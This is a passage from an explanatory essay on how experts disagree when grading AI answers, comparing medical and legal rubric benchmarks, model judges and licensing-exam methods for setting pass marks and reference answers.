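Physicians split most often on criteria about asking for more context (30.0%) and least often on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). A likely reason is that they fill in missing details differently. If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning pregnancy, kidney disease or other medicines, each physician has to imagine the patient. When the evidence is unsettled, physicians can at least agree that a good response should say so.

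Whoever chooses the tasks could therefore reduce disagreement by filling in the missing details. But real patients often leave such details out, so the tasks would become easier to grade and less like real medical practice. The gain might also be modest, because the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the tagged groups may differ in other ways, such as the criteria physicians applied to them.

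The biggest limitation is that 94.1% of items had exactly two graders. When the two disagree, nobody can tell whether one physician holds an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided. No physician graded the same item twice, either, so we can't measure how consistent each physician is. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Similar inconsistency within individual physicians might account for a good part of the disagreement in HealthBench.

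### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) explain disagreement differently in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote 90 prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and had four models answer each one. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then each separately rated all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

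Agreement among the three psychiatrists, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response acknowledges an AI's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores is more reliable than any one score, but its ICC was still only 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening.

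The psychiatrists also disagreed more where a mistake could be most dangerous. Their ratings differed from the average by 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. HealthBench shows a similar but weaker pattern, with physicians splitting on 25.8% of items about emergency referrals.

The scores for boundaries were the most lopsided. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Psychiatrist A's scores ranged from 3 to 5, and C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4. In interviews afterward, C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because someone who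 finds a response cold may close the chat and not try again.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. They argue that more discussion would not resolve the disagreement unless one psychiatrist gave up a defensible position, and that averaging the three judgments would produce one that none of them holds.

This is persuasive for boundaries. But A and C disagreed about whether a response must say outright that it comes from an AI, which the rubric had left open. One sentence in the rubric could settle that, and A and C would then presumably give similar scores, even if one of them disliked the rule. They would still disagree about what the rubric should say, and someone would have to decide.

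The HealthBench data partly test how common such personal standards are. A physician who demands more than colleagues on one criterion, as C did on boundaries, isn't necessarily strict overall, so the 2.4% could miss such differences. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a model that allows for physicians being strict on particular criteria. This halved the share attributed to the criterion, which suggests that such standards account for perhaps 8% of the variance. The large remainder didn't change. Personal standards therefore seem to matter more than general harshness, but most of the disagreement depended on the particular response. Philosophy could still explain some of that, for instance if a physician is stricter only when the patient sounds frightened, but two verdicts per item are too few to tell.

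The studies' results differ partly because of their methods. A score from 1 to 5 for empathy leaves more room for personal standards than a yes-or-no verdict on a specific criterion. With three raters, one unusual rater has a large effect on the result. The form of the ICC that Jafari and colleagues use is also lower when some raters are stricter than others, even if they rank the responses alike.

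Parts of the interviews also support the HealthBench explanation. B described having to imagine who would receive each response, and said a colleague might imagine someone else. C's strict standard came partly from not knowing how isolated users were or whom they could consult. More information about the user might have narrowed some of the gaps that Jafari and colleagues attribute to philosophy.

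The paper's account of C is inconsistent about what the harm ratings mean. It says that 5 was the best score for every quality, but its discussion of the two ratings of potential harm treats a high score as more harm. C gave the highest harm ratings, averaging above 4.7. If a high score means more harm, C found the responses both dangerous and unhelpful, which fits a single strict philosophy. If 5 means harmless, C considered them safer than the other two raters did. The second interpretation seems more likely, because A, who found most responses acceptable, must also have averaged about 4 or more. In that case, C was still strict about boundaries, but there is less reason to think this strictness was part of a wider outlook.

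Principled disagreement is a good explanation for the psychiatrists' differing ratings on boundaries. It is also plausible for the other seven qualities, but largely untested. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so ordinary inconsistency could explain part of the result, and people who explain their ratings afterwards tend to try to make them sound coherent.

### Endorsing a criterion and applying it

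In law and finance, experts can agree almost completely that a criterion is sound and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Scale AI built with 182 professionals. The lawyers held a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. The professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, based on their own work and their clients' questions, and 19,356 criteria.

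Each task's author also wrote its rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. For each criterion, the author chose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a weight within that level's range. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and a program checked that each criterion followed the formatting rules. Scale AI's reviewers also inspected a random sample.

Different experts then judged each finished criterion, marking "agree" if it was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and giving a short written reason either way. They endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. In a separate exercise covering 101 tasks, two experts used the criteria to grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.589 (kappa).

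The difference between 93.9% and 0.589 looks larger than it is, because 93.9% is raw agreement and 0.589 is a kappa, which corrects for chance. Akyürek and colleagues don't give raw agreement for the grading. If the experts had marked half of the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.589 would correspond to about 79% raw agreement. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, reports the same average kappa between a model judge and three legal experts, with raw agreement also at 79%. A fairer comparison is therefore about 94% for endorsing criteria and about 80% for applying them.

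One PRBench task shows how this gap can arise. The question is how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without selling assets at bad prices. One criterion requires the answer to explain a collateral upgrade, such as exchanging corporate bonds for short-term treasury bills. Two finance experts could easily agree that this criterion belongs in the rubric. But if an answer covers such a swap in half a sentence, one expert may count that as an explanation and the other as only a mention.

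Endorsement is also an easy test to pass. The reviewers judged whether a finished criterion, already edited by a colleague, was justified, which is easier than deciding whether they would have written it themselves. They were not asked which criteria were missing or whether the weights were right. Even so, a rejection rate of 6.1% means about one disputed criterion per task, and if that criterion carries 10 points, it can easily change which of two answers scores higher.

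Neither figure shows whether two lawyers working separately would write similar rubrics for the same client. Akyürek and colleagues didn't test this, though it would be the most direct way to find out how much it matters who writes the standard.

### How well do model judges match the experts?

Model judges can agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. In the same PRBench exercise, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the two experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other, while Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed somewhat less. Scale AI chose o4-mini as the judge because it was cheaper to run. GPT-4.1 also agreed with HealthBench's physicians about as often as the physicians agreed with each other.

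*FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, with a panel of three models on 4,052 verdicts about financial reports. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models followed expert panels' scores more closely than a second human panel did. However, the second panel re-scored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

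An older study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a clear gap. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists took part. For each of 25 questions, the experts in each field chose the better overall of two answers, one by GPT-4o and the other by GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 did the same as the model judge.

| Study | Field | Expert with expert | Model judge with expert |
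| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | Kappa 0.589 | Kappa 0.603 (o4-mini) |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Finance | Kappa 0.622 | Kappa 0.694 |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Dietetics | 75% | 64% |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Mental health | 72% | 60% |

Guessing between two options would produce about 50% agreement. GPT-4's agreement with the psychologists was therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect, while the psychologists' agreement with each other was nearly halfway. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by four points in both fields, but its agreement with the psychologists on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%.

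The written explanations suggest why. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone with a couple of vague symptoms what condition they probably had, and GPT-4 often overlooked problems of this kind. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried about overwhelming a client. Members of the public agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time, more often than the experts did.

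GPT-4 is several generations old, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge. The tasks also differed: experts in PRBench checked one specific criterion at a time, while those in the study by Szymanski and colleagues chose between whole answers. Either the older model or the different task could explain the wider gap.

Newer model judges are still unreliable on some criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion, because one that rates completeness accurately may still miss an unsafe answer.

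*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five recent AI judges graded more leniently than native speakers, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The judges had most trouble with criteria that rely on unstated cultural knowledge. Only one expert graded each answer, so the data can't show how far native speakers agree with each other. The researchers work for Perle AI, which has its own network of experts.

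The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time. In one study, the same judge scored 83% when it had to match at least one expert and 51% when it had to match the majority.

Averaging experts' scores can also make a judge look better than the individual experts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, compared judges with the average of two experts and warned against concluding that the judges had outperformed the experts. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.40, a third expert of the same quality would correlate with their average at about 0.48, only because averaging cancels out some of the two experts' individual quirks.

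If a fair comparison shows that a model judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, then replacing one expert grader with the model would change the grades about as much as replacing that expert with another. This is useful because training requires far more grades than a panel of experts could supply.

A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two experts each misjudge 11% of items at random. They will agree about 80% of the time, and so will an expert and a judge that also gets 11% wrong. The judge's mistakes might be scattered like theirs, or they might all concern one type of answer, such as those that leave out a drug interaction. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over a long training run, but reinforcement fine-tuning makes answers that benefit from a consistent mistake more likely.

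High agreement can also hide a dispute among the experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. All 29 graders had the official grading regulation and a reference answer, and they all gave similar scores on ten of the answers.

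The other five answers concerned a company director's authority. Three of them reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the matter, which makes an exception for people who deal with the company in good faith. The regulation doesn't specify how many points to deduct for this omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third, examiner A, gave them 1 or 2.

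Of the 26 models, 22 scored these answers much as the two more generous examiners did, and three gave scores in between. One small model came close to examiner A's scores but didn't match them consistently. Those 22 models came from every developer and price range. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that works for any number of graders, was 0.77 among three leading models and 0.36 among the examiners. The models were more consistent largely because none of them graded as examiner A did.

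One examiner and three answers are too few to show how many Thai lawyers would grade as Examiner A did. But a developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the whole panel will tend to pick one that shares the majority's view. In doing so, the developer decides how heavily to penalize a missing citation, possibly without knowing that the examiners disagreed about it.

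## How do licensing exams set a pass mark, and who has the final say?

Licensing bodies must pass or fail each candidate even when examiners disagree, as two bar examiners might over a missing citation. Testing bodies have therefore developed procedures for choosing a pass mark. Typically, a panel of experts recommends one and a board or court makes the final decision.

The right pass mark depends on what the exam is for. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the testing profession, notes that people tend to see a licence as an entry requirement for a profession, and certification, such as a plastic surgeon's, as a sign of more advanced practice. A licensing panel therefore tries to identify the weakest candidate the public can safely rely on, a much lower standard than good practice.

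### The Angoff method

The Angoff method, described by William Angoff in 1971, is one of the most common ways to set a pass mark for multiple-choice exams. The panel starts by describing a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. In May 2025, 84 practising lawyers, judges, law teachers and bar admission staff did this for the NextGen bar exam, which is replacing the exam that most US states use to license lawyers. Schwartz (2025), who directs psychometrics at the exam's publisher, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), describes the workshop. The panel described a borderline lawyer as someone who knows the core legal concepts, spots significant issues, can do basic research and writes at a functional level, but may still need guidance with complex analysis and professional judgment.

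Each judge then estimates, for each question, what share of borderline candidates would answer correctly. A question that 90% of them would get right counts as 0.9. A judge's ratings add up to the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate. In the modified version that most exams now use, the judges see how the others rated each question, and sometimes how real candidates did on it. They discuss the differences and rate every question again. The pass mark is the average of their second totals.

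Take an invented test with ten questions and four judges. After the discussion, the first judge's ratings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 6.1. The other three judges' totals are 6.5, 7.0 and 6.4, so

pass mark = (6.1 + 6.5 + 7.0 + 6.4) ÷ 4 = 6.5

The standard error estimates how much this average would vary between panels of similar judges. It is the standard deviation of the four judges' totals (0.37) divided by 2, the square root of the number of judges, which gives 0.19.

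If the third judge, whose total was 7.0, were replaced by one whose total is 5.4, the pass mark would drop to 6.1, a change of about two standard errors, even though the questions are the same. On a ten-question test, a candidate would still need seven correct answers unless the board rounded 6.1 down to 6. On a test with 100 such questions, the pass mark would drop from 65 correct answers to 61.

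A larger panel limits the influence of any one judge. If 84 judges all rated the same ten questions, the same replacement would lower the mark by only 0.02. Each NextGen judge had more influence than that, because the panel worked in four rooms on partly different questions. But a large panel doesn't help if the judges share a bias, and the standard error can't show whether they do.

Discussion can lower the standard error without making the judges' estimates more accurate. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, cites earlier research in which judges who had not seen test results discussed their estimates. Discussion brought the estimates closer together, but no closer to the share of candidates who answered correctly. A low standard error in the second round may therefore only mean that the judges persuaded one another, which is a good reason to keep the first-round ratings.

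HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often when they had to imagine details about the patient, and Angoff judges have to imagine the candidate on every question. *Angoff anchor statements* points out that judges usually get little guidance beyond an instruction to picture a minimally acceptable candidate, so NextGen's panel had more help than most. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, judges may picture very different people, specialists may lack general knowledge, and novices' ratings tend to drift towards the average. That drift would make the pass mark too low on an easy test and too high on a hard one. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate a borderline candidate's chances of answering each question correctly.

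The method can also handle partial credit, which matters for rubrics. The US nursing exam, the NCLEX, introduced many partial-credit questions in 2023. *Practice Ready*, an article by NCSBN, the council of nursing regulators that runs the exam, says the council's panels used two variants of the method designed for such questions. In one, the extended Angoff, judges estimate how many points a borderline candidate would earn on a question. A panel could rate a rubric with 30 criteria in the same way.

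### Looking at real answers and real results

Other methods give judges something more concrete to work with. In the bookmark method, a booklet presents the questions from easiest to hardest, in an order based on real candidates' results. Each judge marks the point where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly falls below a set level, often two in three. In the contrasting-groups method, people who know the candidates sort them into competent and not yet competent, and the pass mark goes where the two groups' score distributions cross. (Borderline regression, common in practical medical exams, works from examiners' overall ratings instead.)

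The Hofstee method asks judges directly which pass marks and failure rates they would accept. Suppose that, on average, they would accept a pass mark between 55 and 70 and a failure rate between 5% and 25%. On a graph of failure rate against pass mark, a straight line runs from 25% at a mark of 55 to 5% at a mark of 70, and a curve shows the share of candidates who would fail at each mark. The pass mark is where the line and the curve cross. The line is at 13% at a mark of 64, so 64 would be the pass mark if 13% of candidates scored below it. The NCLEX panels used a related procedure, the Beuk compromise, which asks judges about entry-level nurses as a group.

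For written answers, NextGen's panel used a method called paper selection. Judges read real candidates' answers to a question and each chose two that were just good enough to pass. They then discussed their choices and could change them. Trained graders had already scored the answers, but the judges did not know the scores. If a judge's two choices had received a 3 and a 4, the threshold for that question would lie between those scores.

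On the last day, the panel used the Hofstee method to check the results of the first two methods. Schwartz reports that all three methods gave similar results and that the results were consistent across the four rooms. This is reassuring, but the same people made all the judgments, so all three results could reflect the panel's biases.

### Who sits on the panel?

Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, had 16 nursing professors rate two mock versions of Korea's nursing exam. The professors' pass marks were 74.4 and 76.8, while the customary mark is 60%. The small difference between the professors' two marks could mean that one exam was easier, which a fixed 60% would ignore. The gap of about 15 points between their marks and the customary one means either that 60% lets through nurses who are not ready or that the professors expected too much of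 a borderline candidate. The second explanation is difficult to rule out because the panel included only professors.

NCSBN mixes its panels more deliberately, including nursing educators, nurses in clinical practice, and nurses who have been practising for less than a year. It also seeks a spread of regions, specialties and backgrounds. On NextGen's more senior panel, over 67% of members had held a licence for at least 16 years, although more than 80% had current or recent experience of working with new lawyers.

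The errors judges make probably depend on their experience. Someone who wrote the questions knows why each one matters but may underestimate how hard it is. A recent graduate remembers what was hard but may set the standard by his or her own knowledge, and has seen less of how beginners' mistakes affect patients or clients. A panel with both can correct some of these errors in discussion if the junior members feel free to disagree with the senior ones.

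Who chooses the judges also matters. USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, uses physicians and educators with no affiliation to the programme. For NCLEX, the council's examinations committee nominates the panel and its board of directors approves it. The same board later receives the panel's advice, along with a list of the judges and their qualifications. A board that wanted a lower pass mark could in principle approve judges likely to recommend one, though the list would record whom it chose.

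NCSBN uses separate procedures to choose the exam's tasks, determine the correct answers and set the pass mark. Steven Viger, a senior examinations officer, explains in NCSBN's *Insight Into Action* (2026) that the organization surveys the profession every three years to decide what the exam should cover and runs almost 40 panels a year to write and review questions.

### Who decides?

According to NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026), the board of directors usually considers the expert panel's recommendation when it sets the pass mark, along with the history of the standard and of candidates' performance, a survey of employers and educators about new nurses, and data on school-leavers who want to enter nursing. The board reviews the mark every three years, or when the exam's content changes.

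NCSBN expresses the pass mark in logits, which put candidates' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The mark for registered nurses rose in steps from −0.42 before April 1998 to 0.00 in April 2013. On a question with a difficulty of 0.00, a borderline candidate had a 40% chance at the old mark and has a 50% chance at the new one. The board has kept the mark at 0.00 since then, including when it introduced the partial-credit questions and, most recently, in April 2026.

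A management committee of state medical board members, teachers, practising physicians, residents and members of the public decides the USMLE pass marks. The committee raised the mark for Step 2, the clinical knowledge exam, from 214 to 218 after considering recommendations from outside panels, surveys, trends in candidates' scores, and how precise the scores were (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025*, 2025). Candidates got about two weeks' notice. The committee left the "recommended" minimum for Step 1 unchanged (USMLE, 2024).

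Neither the USMLE announcement nor NCSBN's article gives the mark that the panels recommended, so readers cannot tell whether the committee or the board followed its experts or overruled them. When one group advises and another decides, each can be held responsible for its part, but only by people who can see both the advice and the decision.

The division is clearest in law, where NCBE writes the exam and each state or territory sets its own pass mark. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends a mark between 610 and 620 on a scale from 500 to 750. An advisory panel helped develop the range from the workshop's results and other evidence, and NCBE's trustees approved it. NCBE says in a press release, published in National Law Review as *New Bar Exam Reflects Demands of Increasingly Complex Legal Industry*, that the study will inform "courts'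 independent policy decisions".

| Exam | Who gives expert ratings | Who sets the mark | Latest decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USMLE Step 2 | Physicians and educators from outside the programme | A committee that includes members of the public | Raised from 214 to 218 in 2025 |
| NCLEX for registered nurses | Nurses whom the board has approved | The board of directors | Kept at 0.00 in 2026 |
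| NextGen bar exam | 84 lawyers, judges, teachers and admission staff | Each state or territory | 610 to 620 recommended; jurisdictions choose their own |

The courts are using this freedom differently. California's Supreme Court has adopted the exam from July 2028 and ordered a pass mark equivalent to the current 1,390 out of 2,000, according to Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court approves NextGen bar exam beginning in July 2028*. The Supreme Court of Alabama (2026) will set its own pass mark before the state first gives the exam, also in July 2028. The Arkansas Supreme Court, in *In Re Adoption of Nextgen Bar Examination*, has invited judges, lawyers and the public to comment by the end of 2026 on whether to adopt the exam and where to set the pass mark.

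NCBE's recommended range of 610 to 620 relies heavily on past decisions. It matches the range of 260 to 270 on the old exam point for point, so a state that wants to keep its current standard can look up the new number. NCBE based the range on the workshop and on the results of candidates who took both the old exam and a prototype of the new one. Smith (2025), another NCBE psychometrician, explains that NCBE had to recommend a range before the new exam's first live administration. Deborah Merritt, a legal scholar quoted in the ABA Journal, stresses that the two exams test a different mix of knowledge and skills. If she is right, a pass mark that fails the same share of candidates as before could still fail different people.

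States also change their pass marks without a new exam. FindLaw reports that five states lowered theirs in 2023, and that Washington lowered its mark by six points retroactively, so that people who had taken the exam since 2020 could reapply. Some people who had failed now qualified, though the court had no new evidence of their abilities.

Any pass mark will produce some errors, whoever sets it. NCSBN estimates that if registered-nurse candidates immediately retook the exam with different questions, 90% would get the same result. At that rate, about 19,000 of the 192,916 US-educated candidates who first took the exam in 2025 would get a different result. Most of them would presumably be people close to the mark, whose results depend almost as much on which questions they get as on which judges set the mark.

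### Is every pass mark arbitrary?

In 1978 the American education researcher Gene Glass reviewed the methods then used to set pass marks and concluded that all of them were arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises, and that some contradicted each other. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text for test specialists, quotes him calling standard setting "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". In his paper, available online as Glass (2022), he argues that arbitrary marks have such unpredictable consequences that testers should either make them less arbitrary or give them up and find safer ways to use test results.

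James Popham, another education researcher, replied that a judgment need not be capricious. A panel that knows the job, studies the questions and can give reasons for its ratings does more than pick a number. Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven also defended pass marks on the basis of how they are used. In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn summarizes their argument as the claim that improving education justifies a pass mark, whatever its technical merits, but isn't sure the summary is entirely fair.

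The argument that pass marks are needed in practice is stronger for licences than for schools. A school can report a pupil's score without setting a pass mark, but a state has to either grant or refuse a medical licence. Without a pass mark, it would have to license everyone or no one. Glass's proposal to give up pass marks is therefore not much help to a licensing body, even if his criticism of how they are set is correct.

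Popham's reply also leaves part of the criticism unanswered. Two careful panels can recommend different marks, each for good reasons, and a careful procedure doesn't show which mark is right. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, a recent study of whether models can help with these ratings, accepts that there is no gold standard and that the result depends on the method and the panel. According to *Module 18*, more and more specialists came to reject the idea that a true pass mark exists independently of the panel and that the panel estimates it. The module quotes Lorrie Shepard's view that the standard is "a psychological construct in the judges' minds". If so, there is no correct mark to compare with the 6.5 in the example, and the standard error of 0.19 measures only how much the judges differ.

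Michael Kane, a measurement specialist, proposed a way to evaluate pass marks without needing a correct one to compare them against. *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (Kane, 1994) separates the assumption that the pass mark corresponds to a described level of performance from the assumption that this level suits the purpose of the exam. A bar exam panel could choose a score that matches its description perfectly and still have described a level of performance unsuitable for licensing lawyers. In an article for The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine, Kane adds that statistics can inform the choice of a standard, but policymakers have to make it.

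Kane sorts the evidence for a pass mark into three kinds. Procedural evidence concerns how the panel worked, including who the judges were, how they were trained and whether they understood the task. NextGen's procedural evidence is good, since the workshop lasted three days and the judges reported their confidence in short surveys along the way. But confident, well-trained judges can still expect too much or too little of candidates.

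Internal evidence is about consistency, such as between judges, between rounds or between the four rooms. The standard error is useful largely as a measure of this consistency. A panel whose judges disagree widely gives a board little basis for setting a pass mark, but agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it.

External evidence compares the pass mark with something outside the panel's ratings, such as another method's result or how people perform in their jobs. NCSBN's survey of employers is external evidence, but it covers only nurses who passed, and no one can observe how those who failed would have treated patients. For lawyers, some of this evidence exists, because a score of 265 on the old bar exam was a pass in one state and a fail in another. A state with a higher pass mark could look at complaints against lawyers whom a neighbouring state licensed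 with scores below that mark. The lawyers whom Washington admitted after its retroactive change would be another useful group to follow. These comparisons could show that a pass mark was clearly too high or too low, though they would not give an exact one.

Three US professional associations have turned many of these ideas into rules in their joint *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Under the 2014 edition, testing bodies should document how and why they chose a pass mark, let judges use their knowledge sensibly, and check the mark against outside data where they can. The *Standards* are not law, but US courts treat them as an authority on testing practice. The associations are now revising them, and their committee hopes to be more open about where its members disagree.

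The *Standards* also say that a licensing mark should depend on the competence the job requires, and that testers should not adjust it to control how many people pass. The Hofstee method is hard to reconcile with this, because it asks judges what failure rates are acceptable. Schwartz says the NextGen panel's answers served as guardrails and did not dictate the outcome. That use seems reasonable, but the answers can only serve as guardrails if they would sometimes change the mark.

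### What carries over to AI training?

AI developers could easily adopt the same methods of panel selection and record-keeping. NCSBN's board knows who its judges were and what qualified them, while the contractors who write rubrics for AI developers often work under non-disclosure agreements. A developer could publish its judges' specialties, experience and types of clients without naming anyone. It could also keep a record of the ratings they gave before any discussion. If the Thai bar examiners' regulation had gone through such a procedure, whoever set the deduction for a missing citation would have known that one examiner in three wanted a severe one.

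AI developers could also separate advice from decision, though this would change how they work. In OpenAI's medical guide, the same authors wrote the grading instructions, chose the threshold and revised both. A developer could instead ask a panel of clinicians to recommend weights and thresholds, let a different group decide, and publish the recommendation alongside the decision and the reasons for any difference. The decision would be less independent than in law, where it is made by a court that doesn't work for NCBE, but users could still see when a company had overruled its experts.

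Paper selection may be the most useful method to borrow, because experts would judge real answers instead of imagining a candidate. They could read a range of model answers to one tenant's question, without seeing the scores, and choose two that a supervising lawyer would only just approve. If those answers score 0.45 and 0.60 on the rubric, the pass mark for that task lies between the two. If a barely acceptable answer scores higher than a clearly good one, the rubric needs fixing before anyone sets a pass mark. Alibaba's medical benchmark similarly bases its threshold on physicians' actual answers, but it uses their average, which describes a typical physician rather than a borderline one.

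Training often has no equivalent of a pass mark, because GRPO only compares answers with each other. In a sense, this is one of the safer uses of scores that Glass wanted, since it doesn't require anyone to decide what score is good enough.

Adding a pass mark to the reward brings the problem back. In the earlier example, four answers scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and training neither encouraged nor discouraged the middle two. If the reward is instead 1 for reaching a pass mark of 0.5 and 0 for falling short, the middle two get 1, and training encourages them as strongly as the best answer. Raising the mark to 0.6 drops their reward to 0, so training discourages them as strongly as the worst answer.

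A licensing mark would also be the wrong target for such a reward. Once all the model's answers to a task reach the mark, the model stops learning from that task. If the mark is set at the level of the weakest lawyer the public can safely rely on, training would stop roughly there. Licensing methods fit better where a developer must make a yes-or-no decision, as when OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model that fails too many examples in a safety category.

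A model may not resemble any borderline candidate. Exams combine many answers into one score because people's abilities tend to go together, and the NCLEX relies on this when it gives each candidate a single level of ability. A nurse at the pass mark should correctly answer 88% of easy questions (difficulty −2) and 12% of hard ones (difficulty +2). On equal numbers of each, a model that answered half the easy questions and half the hard ones correctly would have the same total. No panel would call it borderline, because it would miss far more of the easy questions than a borderline nurse.

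A panel could deal with this by setting separate pass marks for emergencies, drug doses and other areas where a strong result elsewhere should not make up for a weak one. Each mark would need its own ratings and enough test cases to measure the model's performance, so the cost would rise quickly. Licensing bodies never find out how the candidates they failed would have treated patients, but a developer can keep the answers that fell just below the mark and ask other clinicians whether those answers would have been safe to use.

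## How can a reference answer be made when experts disagree?

Angoff judges estimate how candidates will score against an answer key that someone else has settled. When experts disagree about the key, a developer can take a vote, have them discuss the question, collect their views in anonymous rounds, or give each answer credit according to how many experts support it. The best choice depends largely on why they disagree. A colleague can point out a fracture that a radiologist overlooked, but two lawyers may both read a file correctly and still weigh the same risk differently.

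### Majority vote

Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one expert's error doesn't make another's more likely, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, nearly ten percentage points more often than any one expert.

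Experts who learned from the same textbooks and guidelines tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from voting. If they share all their mistakes, voting adds nothing. Suppose all three experts learned an outdated rule that gives the wrong answer on 10% of questions. To be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 88.9% of the rest. If their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right on 96.6% of those remaining questions, or 86.9% of all questions. With eleven fully independent experts, each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 98.8% of the time, but if everyone follows the outdated rule, a panel of any size can be right at most 90% of the time.

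On a question that most experts get wrong, a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single expert. If three experts each have an independent 30% chance of recognizing a rare disease, a majority of them will recognize it 21.6% of the time.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used majority votes to build training rubrics at the Chinese technology company Ant Group. For each of 7,034 medical questions, three physicians separately chose the better of two answers. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest. If each physician independently picked the truly better answer 82% of the time, the three would be unanimous about as often, and their majority would be right 91% of the time. But the same figures could arise if physicians simply want different things from an answer, in which case the vote only shows which preference was more common among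 the three.

GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric from the question, the two answers and the winning preference. Its instructions did not include the vote count, so it could not treat a two-to-one split differently from a unanimous vote. One physician reviewed each draft, a second audited the changes, and both had to agree. They agreed on 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round and on all of them by the third. The physicians spent 632 hours, or about five and a half minutes per rubric, which left little time to ask why a colleague had voted the other way.

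### Adjudication of eye photographs

In adjudication, graders settle a disagreement by discussion, or another expert decides it. On a yes-or-no question, a third expert who breaks ties without hearing the first two experts' reasons produces the same result as a majority vote of all three. This tie-breaking saves time because the third expert can skip the questions on which the first two agree, but it improves the answers only if the third expert is better than the first two.

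Discussion can add more, as Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) found in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*. The researchers, most of them at Google, studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs of the eye on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced stage. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The specialists' final consensus put 210 of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade at moderate disease or worse.

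| Graders | Share of those 210 cases found |
| --- | --- |
| Each retina specialist before discussion | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority of the three retina specialists | 88.1% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 74.9% to 76.4% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |

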